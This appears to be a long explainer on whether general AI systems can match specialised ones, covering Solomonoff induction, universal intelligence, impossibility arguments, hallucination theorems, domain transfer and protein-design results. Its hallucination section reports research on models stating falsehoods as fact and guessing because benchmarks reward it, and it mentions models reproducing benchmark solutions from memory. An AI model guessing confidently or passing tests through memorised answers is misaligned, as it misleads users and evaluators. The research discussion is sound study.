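All these experiments measure simplicity in a language that the researchers chose, and they test particular networks. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, proposed a predictor that would compete with every possible program at once. It predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and any data on a computer can take that form. Each prediction is a probability, and its cost is

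log₂(1 / the probability given to what actually happened).

Log loss is based on the probability a learner gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 0.15 bits for 90%, and 3.3 bits for 10%. The total loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on each outcome.

Suppose a harbour master has two assistants who forecast each morning whether the ferry will be late. Anna always gives a 90% chance that it will be on time. Bruno thinks late and on-time days alternate, starting with a late day, and gives a 90% chance to whichever comes next in that pattern. The harbour master trusts Anna more, so she gives Anna's forecasts a weight of three quarters and Bruno's a weight of one quarter. Over four days the ferry is late, on time, late and on time. Anna gave that sequence a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081, and Bruno gave it 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The harbour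 master uses the weighted average of these two probabilities, which is 0.1701.

Bruno's total loss is 0.61 bits and the harbour master's is 2.56, so her regret against him is 1.95 bits. It can never go above 2 bits, however long she keeps forecasting and whatever the ferry does. Her average always includes a quarter of the probability Bruno gives, and dividing a probability by four adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits to the loss. By the fifth morning Bruno accounts for 96% of her average, so her forecast is close to his.

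The same argument works for any list of predictors. If predictor i has weight wᵢ and gives the sequence x a probability νᵢ(x), the mixture gives it

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

This sum is at least wᵢνᵢ(x), so the regret against predictor i is at most log₂(1/wᵢ).

Solomonoff treated every program as a possible explanation of the data. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Marcus Hutter's short guide to the field, gives an equivalent definition: the probability of a sequence is the chance that a computer running a random program produces output that starts with that sequence. The method keeps every explanation that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

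Suppose a specialist has a program of 1,000 bits. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than the specialist in total. That is at most 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions, and a millionth of a bit over a billion. Over 500 predictions the guarantee is worthless, because someone who gave every digit a probability of one half would lose only 500 bits. If the specialist's program is a gigabyte (8 billion bits), the guarantee is worthless for at least the first 8 billion predictions.

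This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible sequences, the mixture still does no better than giving every digit a probability of one half. But that rule is itself a short program on the list, so on a patternless sequence the mixture loses only a few bits more than the rule does, however long the sequence is. The mixture can save thousands of bits on sequences with a pattern, and the small losses on patternless sequences offset those savings in the average.

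### What a specialist would have to know

Good specialists often rely on large amounts of code and data, so a gigabyte-sized specialist is a problem for Solomonoff's guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most of that material may be easy to obtain. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can download it, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it for someone who knows the play. They therefore give Solomonoff's predictor access to all the information its owner already has, which could include a copy of the whole web, and measure the length of programs relative to that information.

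Their theorem from 2026 concerns a rival program p, data x and a vantage point q. It states that

regret ≤ (bits needed to describe x using q) − (bits needed to describe x using q and p),

apart from a constant that depends only on the reference computer. The right-hand side is the information about the data that the rival contains and the vantage point doesn't. The proof has two main steps. A universal predictor with access to the rival's code does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, because it can run that code. Giving this predictor q as well costs at most another constant, so the only advantage it can have over a predictor with q alone is what the rival's code reveals about the data.

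Suppose a program for predicting tides is eight million bits long, but most of it is public software and almanacs, and the programmer added only 300 bits of information about the coming tides. Solomonoff's original guarantee allows a regret of eight million bits, while the new one allows about 300 if the learner has the same software and almanacs. The program could even contain an endless supply of random digits without raising the new limit, because they hold almost no information about tides.

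Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create such information. An engineer who begins from the same starting point and adds 500 bits of new code can expect to beat the universal predictor by about 500 bits at most. A rival can do much better only if it has facts that the general system lacks, such as what a fisherman has learned from watching one bay for forty years.

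They suggest using this ideal universal predictor to diagnose real systems. Image classifiers that sort water birds from land birds often rely on whether the background contains water. If the universal predictor would avoid that mistake when trained on the same pictures, a better learning method might avoid it too. If it would make the same mistake, the pictures don't contain enough information, and the developers have to supply more.

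The theorem means that specialisation gives no advantage of its own in prediction. A specialist's advantage comes from its information, which a general system could also have. But the theorem assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't show how much a real system loses when it has to divide limited capacity among several domains.

### Objections to universal prediction

The most obvious objection is that nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor. Computing the mixture exactly would require knowing which programs will run for ever without producing another digit, which is a version of the halting problem. A computer can approximate the mixture by running all programs side by side and giving each a share of time equal to its weight, but that makes a 1,000-bit specialist 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times slower, a factor with 302 digits.

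In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam found a deeper problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a sequence of binary digits that it predicts badly, by computing its prediction before each digit and then choosing the digit to which it gives the lower probability. The predictor loses at least one bit per digit on this sequence. But a program that runs a copy of the predictor and predicts the opposite loses almost nothing, and takes about the same time. Adding that program to the predictor's list creates a new predictor, but the same method produces a sequence that the new one predicts badly too.

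So every learner that anyone can build, general or specialised, has unlimited regret on some sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also examines an attempt by Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin to avoid this result by widening the list to include programs that may stop producing output. The mixture over this wider list is itself on the list, which seems to answer Putnam, but Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's trick still works because each prediction is a ratio of two probabilities from the mixture. A computer can approach each probability steadily from below, but their ratio may move up and down, so nobody can tell how close an approximation is.

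Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the method is uncomputable and defend it as an ideal that shows how well any accessible method could do. They add that a sequence designed to defeat the ideal predictor would take longer to produce than any computable function of its length. Defeating a real system is much easier, but it still takes someone who can run a copy of it and choose data that make its predictions fail. A human opponent might do this, but ordinary weather and tides don't.

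The guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge by saying 50%. Many decisions don't allow that. If every prediction must be 0 or 1, an adversary can make all of them wrong, while one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" would have been right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem fails in that case. The predictor still does well if a program generates the data without randomness. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that the number of wrong predictions is then at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

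Another objection is that a sequence's complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by no more than the length of a translator between them, which is the same for every sequence. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, no sequence becomes more than 5,000 bits simpler or more complex. Jan Leike argued in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that Solomonoff induction therefore succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language.

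In the short run, the choice of language can determine the predictions. For any sequence, someone can design a language with a one-letter command that prints it. The odd cubic that fits the three observations at 4, 8 and 11 would be simple in a language built around it. Sterkenburg argues that simplicity doesn't explain why the method works. The proof of the bound only requires every program to have some weight, and any predictor favours what is simple in some language. He therefore considers the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal nearly empty, because any real method counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of language.

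Defenders can reply that the choice stops mattering with enough data, or that computers can approximate the method. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that they can't rely on both replies, because the predictions of different versions of the ideal method converge as data accumulates, but computable approximations lose that property.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that we stop looking for an absolute kind of simplicity. They treat the languages people already have as part of people's starting point, and count a method as simple if it is easy to reach from there. A language with a special command for next year's football results would be good for predicting them, but nobody has such a language. This view is compatible with Sterkenburg's advice to find out which data a learner's assumptions suit. Neither position gives a reason to expect a specialist to beat a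 general system that has the same information and enough computing power.

### Measuring universal intelligence

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter extended these ideas from prediction to action. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent takes actions, and the environment returns observations and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

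Legg and Hutter limit the environments to those a program can simulate, partly because most others would have too little structure to learn from. The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = the sum, over all such environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Majumdar's terms this is an average score over one particular task distribution. An environment with a 20-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 40-bit description. Driving through a real city would take a very long program to describe, so skill at driving alone would barely affect the score.

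The measure has the same problems as Solomonoff induction. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects simplicity as a reason for the weights.

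The choice of language does more harm to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so it can correct a bad starting bias, but an agent learns only about the actions it tries. Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with choosing the actions that have the highest expected reward. They construct a language that gives a very short description to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. As long as AIXI follows the routine, everything it sees is consistent with this environment, so it never finds evidence against it. If the routine predicts one digit in three correctly, AIXI keeps getting one in three right, when tossing a coin would get half.

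Leike and Hutter can push AIXI's score as close as they like to the lowest possible by changing the language in this way. They can also bring almost any policy close to the highest score, including one that does nothing. They regard such languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translators to and from a standard language, but choosing that standard raises the same problem.

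They also prove a result that doesn't depend on the language or on any weights. If one policy does better than another in some environment, it does worse in some computable environment, meaning one that a program can pose. The proof finds a situation in which the two policies act differently, and builds an environment that rewards the second policy's choice for ever and punishes the first's. This is again a trade-off between environments, and the loss is harmless if the punishing environments never occur.

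An agent can escape a bad starting bias by exploring more. Leike and Hutter describe one design that approaches the best possible average performance in every computable environment, whatever language it starts with. To do so, it has to keep trying actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and some of them may lead into traps it can never escape.

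## Do other impossibility arguments rule out general intelligence?

The no-free-lunch theorems limit AI in practice only if all possible problems are about equally likely. Other arguments against general intelligence don't depend on that assumption. They are based on the mix of tasks a system is given, the complexity of the human mind, or the errors any system must make when people can ask it anything.

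One way to test such an argument is to apply it to people. If it implies that people aren't generally intelligent either, it can't show that machines will fall short of them. Showing that a system could fail also doesn't show that it would fail often or that its failures would be serious. A wave 200 metres high would sink a ferry, for example, but such waves are too rare to make ferries unsafe.

### Does generality depend on the tasks?

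Majumdar holds that generality is undefined without a task distribution, and sets nine requirements for a system to count as an AGI under a given distribution. The most basic is breadth, meaning that the system must reach a pass mark on all but a share δ of tasks. Others include learning new tasks quickly, benefiting from earlier ones, and judging correctly how likely it is to succeed.

He proves that the same system can qualify under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. He compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly.

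This is true of everyone. A midwife who is competent at delivering babies would be incompetent if her only tasks were multiplying ten-digit numbers in her head. Majumdar accepts this, writing that people don't satisfy any formal notion of generality. He concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a category error unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and how to score them. A forecaster can do that, for example by predicting that "by 2035 one system will do 95% of the tasks people are now paid for, as well as a typical professional and no more expensively". This prediction has a definite meaning, and Majumdar's theorem gives no reason to think it false.

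### How much damage can a small shift do?

Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can destroy generality. He measures a change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of tasks. If a new disease replaces 3% of a hospital's ordinary cases, the distance is 0.03.

His proof adds a task that the system fails. If that task makes up a share η of the new distribution, the system fails at least that often, so it loses breadth when η is greater than δ, the failure rate the definition allows. The shift in the proof therefore can't be arbitrarily small. If the hospital tolerates failure in 5% of cases, the shift has to be more than five percentage points.

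By the definition of the distance, a shift of size e can raise the probability of any set of tasks by at most e, so it can raise a system's failure rate by at most e. If the hospital tolerates failure in 5% of cases, a system that fails in 1% keeps its breadth under every shift of up to four percentage points. A system that fails in 4.9% can lose its breadth after a shift of slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point, even though patients would hardly notice the rise in its failure rate.

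The requirement that a system accurately judge its own chances of success is easier to break, although Majumdar's proof doesn't use it. This requirement applies to every level of confidence, however rarely the system expresses it. Suppose a system is 99% sure on only one task in a million, and is right. If we add two tasks per million on which it is 99% sure but wrong, it becomes badly overconfident at that level, but makes only two more mistakes per million tasks.

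Some shifts that look small to a person are very large by this measure. Suppose a sorting machine reads addresses that a printer always puts in exactly the same place, until a worn roller moves every address half a millimetre to the left. No address is where it used to be, so the total variation distance is 100 points, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance suits this case better. In its simplest form, it is the average distance tasks have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is half a millimetre. Majumdar defines this measure but doesn't use it in his theorems.

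A small shift in this sense can do great damage. If the machine misreads any address that is more than a tenth of a millimetre out of place, it now misreads all of them. But suppose an address has to move at least two millimetres before the machine misreads it. If the roller moves addresses by varying amounts that average half a millimetre, at most a quarter of them can have moved that far. In general, the failure rate rises by at most

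w / d,

where w is the average shift and d is the smallest distance between a task the system handles and one it fails. So the danger depends on how close a system's failures lie to its ordinary tasks, and engineers have to find that out by testing. People have failures close to ordinary tasks too. Someone who replaces every letter on a page with the next one in the alphabet has changed each letter by only one place, but a fluent reader can no longer read the page.

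### Does anything limit transfer between domains?

Majumdar says that his results rule out "unbounded generalization across task families under finite resources". The theorem behind this concerns a system that practises on n tasks from a distribution. The expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average score on new tasks from the same distribution is at most

√(2I / n),

where I measures how much the trained system reveals about the particular tasks it practised on. If I is 50, the gap is at most ten percentage points after 10,000 tasks and one point after a million.

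This limits the gap between practice scores and scores on new tasks, much like the guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues calculated from the size of a compressed network. It doesn't limit transfer between domains, because all the tasks come from a single distribution. By Majumdar's own formula, a small I makes the gap small, so practice scores are most reliable when I is small. He concludes the opposite, that when I is small, gains measured in practice can't reliably show large gains on new tasks.

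### Is the human mind too complex to model?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the much stronger thesis of their 2022 book, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they argue, comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system keeps evolving, never reaches equilibrium, and behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematics can model it only in part, so they conclude that no program can reproduce its behaviour.

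The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 have £13,150 on average, while a typical one has 52p.

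Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic too, so the situations an AI system meets in use will never match its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee that it will perform well in use.

However, the gamble is easy to model. An observer can quickly learn the rule and calculate both averages, because the rule stays the same even as the gambler's wealth changes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems don't have such simple regularities. Their case therefore depends on that claim, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish.

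People also learn from the past, so they have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith make an exception for them, saying that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But they are materialists, so they believe a physical organ does this, and they don't identify anything in the brain that a machine couldn't have. A machine also doesn't have to model a brain to match what it does. Chess programs, for example, beat Magnus Carlsen without modelling how he thinks.

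### The objection from computability

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith appeal to theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a closed and bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training may never find such a network, even if it exists, and that the theorems assume a fixed function and a fixed range. This is a good reply, because the theorems show what a network could represent rather than what it can learn.

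Another objection starts from the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible history and couldn't predict what happens in an open environment.

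The point about measurement only rules out copying a particular brain particle by particle. Evolution produced brains without measuring one first, and engineers don't build language models by copying brains. The point about prediction would also rule out general intelligence in people. A midwife lives through only one history and can't predict an open environment. If an exact simulation of her, connected to a suitable body, delivered babies as well as she does, its inability to predict the future would limit it no more than hers limits her.

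### The objection from progress

Supporters of AGI also point to rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses private code, leading models scored about 23% when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test.

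Memorised solutions raise a model's score, but some of the faulty tests lowered scores by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro is also harder, and that a flawed benchmark doesn't show that models lack the ability.

They also make the stronger prediction that tests with constantly renewed problems will show machines failing on sequences of words absent from their training data. Results in mathematics already count heavily against this. By December 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and their training data could not have contained the proofs because nobody had found them. Proof-checking software verified several of the proofs, so flawed tests can't explain the results.

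Mathematics is a favourable case for machines, though, because its rules don't change. Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with conversation and practical life, where conditions change. Software development is closer to these, since requirements change and programs have to work with other programs. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for high error rates and outages, but they also call language models "very effective and efficient" in software work when people review the output carefully. Their criticism is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show that machines will never do it well.

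### Must every system make mistakes?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every computable language model must hallucinate in some possible world. Their proof extends Putnam's trick for defeating one predictor to a list of systems. A quizmaster could use the same method against a numbered list of contestants if he knew in advance what each would say. He would make the correct answer to the first question something that contestant 1 won't say, the correct answer to the second something that neither contestant 1 nor 2 will say, and so on. Contestant 7 would then get every question wrong from the seventh onwards. In the proof, the contestants are language models and the quizmaster's answers are the facts of the world.

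The list could also include a person, if a computer could in principle reproduce her answers. But like Putnam's argument, the proof shows only that failure is possible in a world whose facts depend on how those on the list answer.

A system can get infinitely many questions wrong and still rarely make a mistake in practice. Suppose half of all the questions people ask are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on for ever. A system that fails on every question from number 21 onwards gives a wrong answer only about once in a million times. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can bring the probability of error as close to zero as anyone wants, even in a world like the quizmaster's.

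Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions, which works because very long questions are rare. The program needs an enormous amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters. They don't recommend this method, but they show that no other method can do much better without assumptions about language. Real systems need far less data because their inductive bias suits the patterns in language.

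The result also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that intelligent systems have to deal with new times, places and tasks. He concludes from Hume's problem of induction that any system that generalises will sometimes be wrong, and says the same is true of people. He accepts that errors can become rare in restricted domains, so his argument doesn't show how often a system will fail.

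A system can avoid errors by saying "I don't know", but one that always says it is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what a system gives up if it is never wrong. No program can answer yes to every statement provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic, answer no to every disprovable one, and also give some response to all other statements. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually settle every provable or disprovable statement, but it will run for ever on the rest. If it has to stop at some point and say "I don't know", it will sometimes stop before finding a proof or disproof that exists. Mathematicians face the same choice when they decide whether to keep looking for a proof. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful questions a system would have to leave unanswered, and Imamura doesn't estimate the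 number.

Some results do concern how often errors occur. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), an algorithm receives examples from an unknown language in a known collection and has to produce new valid ones. For some collections, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 100%, however many examples it receives. But these collections are mathematical constructions, and nothing in the theorem suggests that the facts people ask about resemble them.

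*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum error rate for ordinary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model after only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates roughly how many don't appear at all. At this stage, a model learns to imitate the text it has seen, so it gives dates even for people whose birthdays it never saw. Each guess has about one chance in 365 of being right, and a person who had to guess a stranger's birthday would do no better.

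But people can decline to guess, and so can a model after further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to every question it couldn't handle. They argue that models keep guessing largely because most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four more right and scores 64, but also gives 36 false answers. If the benchmark deducted a point for each false answer, the second model would score only 28.

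*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models by having them answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold an answer when the two attempts disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

How much an error matters depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. They propose giving the model the penalty for a mistake along with the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

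## Does one general model lose to specialised ones in practice?

None of these theorems shows that taking on a second job makes a system worse at the first. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this does happen, because every real system has limited memory, data and computing power. They conclude that we should use separate AIs to predict protein structures and to fold laundry. This is a claim about trade-offs, so it can be tested.

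### The argument from finite resources

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of energy for training. If she divides it equally among ten tasks, each gets a tenth, and as the number of tasks grows to include everything computable, each task's share approaches zero. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no definition of AGI that covers every computable task is feasible.

They support the same conclusion for shorter lists of tasks with examples from biology and business. An organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them, and a firm that falls below its market's standard fails. Their main AI example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shape a protein folds into. They expect a system that also folds laundry to predict protein shapes less well "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by using separate parts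 of itself for separate jobs.

The infinite case matters little for real systems, since nobody trains a model on every computable task. For a finite list of tasks, the argument relies on the assumptions that training in one domain helps little in another and that the general model has no more resources than the specialised one.

The assumption that general and specialised models have equal budgets often fails. Suppose a laboratory can raise $10 million to train a protein specialist, while a company that sells one model to lawyers, programmers and chemists can raise $1 billion. If the company spends 2% of that on proteins, it spends $20 million, twice what the laboratory has. The company still faces a trade-off, because dropping law would free some money for proteins, although it would also lose the lawyers' fees.

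### How practice in one domain affects another

Whether practice carries over depends on how a neural network learns. For each batch of examples, the training software works out the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the error would rise if each setting increased slightly. It then moves every setting a little in the direction that lowers the error. When two domains share the same settings, a step that helps domain A changes the error in domain B by about

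−η (g_A · g_B),

where η is the size of the step and g_A and g_B are the two gradients. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

Suppose a tiny model has two settings, and its gradient is (3, 1) for contract law and (2, −1) for chemistry. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 6 − 1 = 5. This is positive, so a step that improves the model's law also improves its chemistry. If the chemistry gradient were (−1, 2), the result would be −3 + 2 = −1, and the same step would make its chemistry slightly worse, a case researchers call conflicting gradients.

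When the conflict persists, training settles on a compromise that suits neither domain, which is called negative transfer. A baker with one oven has the same problem if her bread bakes best at 230 degrees and her meringues at 100. If the damage grows with the square of the temperature error, the best single setting is 165 degrees, which ruins both. A second oven would avoid the compromise.

A larger network has more room to keep domains apart in this way. Random directions also overlap less in a space with more dimensions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.00003 for a model with a billion settings. Real gradients aren't random, so this is only a rough reason to think that unrelated domains mostly don't interfere with each other in a large model.

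Forgetting is a related problem that arises when a model learns domains one after another. Once training moves from law to chemistry, no legal examples remain to correct a step that makes the model worse at law. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. At each stage they kept the version that did best in the current domain, regardless of how it did in earlier ones. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in examples from earlier domains, but this takes computing power that could have been used on new ones.

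Many large models also use routing, in which a small component called a router chooses a few of the network's many blocks to process each piece of text. A model with 64 blocks that uses two at a time can store far more than it could if every block had to run for every word. Goldfeder and colleagues see the use of routing as an admission that sharing all of a model's settings among all tasks doesn't work well.

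Routing shows that using every setting for every task is wasteful, but it doesn't show that separate systems would do better. The blocks in a model with a router are not separate experts in subjects such as law or chemistry. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between a text's topic and the blocks the router chose. The choice seemed to depend more on grammar. Developers also train the blocks and the router together, as one model.

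Training on one domain also helps with others that share its structure. Physics and finance use much of the same algebra, and careful reading is as useful for a laboratory protocol as for a lease. A general model practises these skills in every domain that needs them. This helps most in domains with little data of their own.

### What happens when researchers mix domains

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes close to a direct test of whether domains trade off against each other. The researchers took a language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on 14 million worked examples from several domains. They then made five experts by training copies of the model further, each in one domain, on problems whose answers a program could check. They trained another copy on all five domains mixed together. The model is small by current standards and has little spare capacity, so any serious competition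 between domains ought to show up.

| Test | Domain | Expert in that domain | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Coding | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Coding | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Science | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.9 | 93.5 |
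| IFBench | Following instructions | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 | Using tools | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixed model beat the expert on six of the nine tests, nearly tied on a seventh, and lost by about two points on both coding tests. It trained for 1,000 steps in total, an average of 200 per domain, while each expert trained for 400 steps on its one domain. It used about 10,000 hours of processor time, compared with nearly 16,000 for the five experts together. Against experts trained for only 200 steps each, making the total training equal, the mixed model scored an average of 4.15 points higher.

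The mixed model may have lost at coding only because it was trained less on coding. But the researchers also found signs of interference. When they combined the settings of the coding and mathematics experts, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 77.7 to 80.3, but on LiveCodeBench v5 it fell from 65.0 to 60.4. Combining the coding expert with the tool-use expert raised both coding scores. The mixed training also made the model much worse at checking its own intermediate steps, which does not show up in any of the nine scores.

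The experts in this experiment are closer to generalists with extra practice in one subject than to pure specialists, because they all began with the same 14 million examples. The results suggest that extra practice doesn't have to be narrow to work, but they don't show how a model trained only on code would have done.

The effects also depend on which domains are involved. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), practice in almost any other domain improved a model's mathematics. Science benefited less, and logic puzzles gained very little. Practice in science made the model worse at logic whichever came first, which is a real trade-off. With three domains, logic followed by mathematics and then science worked much better than the reverse, so developers can avoid some losses by changing the order instead of giving up a domain.

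### Do models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others?

If domains competed strongly for capacity, we might expect the best coding models to be weak elsewhere. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for patterns like this in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. He compared 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, on twelve tests that included academic knowledge, scientific programming and paid professional work.

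Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on each of the others. The average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Models' average scores on the other eleven tests accounted for 77% of the variation in their scores on professional tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten tests in 156 models.

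But these correlations don't rule out trade-offs. Households with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars because some households are richer than others, but each still has to choose whether to spend its next pound on the house or the car. Similarly, a model with a larger training budget can be better at both law and chemistry, even if computing time used for one can't be used for the other.

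One way to deal with this is to compare models with similar resources. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' general ability, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When he adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. His sample was too small to estimate the drop precisely, and the plausible range includes no drop at all.

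Ryan Kearns adjusted for model size instead of date in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So a good part of the pattern comes from some models having more resources than others, but abilities still tend to rise together among models of similar size.

Models that do well in one domain do not always do well in another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranked models in 56 academic subjects and found that most of the rankings were close to the overall one, but the ranking in college mathematics, the furthest from it, had a correlation of 0.44. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

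All these studies compare language models, most of which are generalists trained on similar material. None of the samples include AlphaFold, a specialised system that can't take tests in other fields such as law. The correlations are evidence against severe trade-offs among generalists, but only a direct comparison can show whether a generalist performs as well as a good specialist.

### Proteins

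Protein design allows a comparison between general and specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes how general models designed new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes the company's earlier approach, a specialised model called GPT-4b micro that learned from protein data enriched with information about evolution and function.

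The main laboratory test used small proteins that stick to a chosen target, which can be a first step towards a drug. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes for all five targets. For one target, it first suggested how the protein and target might interact, then wrote and ran programs to look for shapes that would support this. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected the candidates to make.

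The laboratory tested 322 proteins, of which 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The number of working proteins also varied between targets, from 18 for one to 1 for another.

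General models did better in tests on a computer. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists these results:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

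The 43.7% came from an unreleased model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task, so the lead depends on which general model one picks. Memorised answers may also have raised some of the scores.

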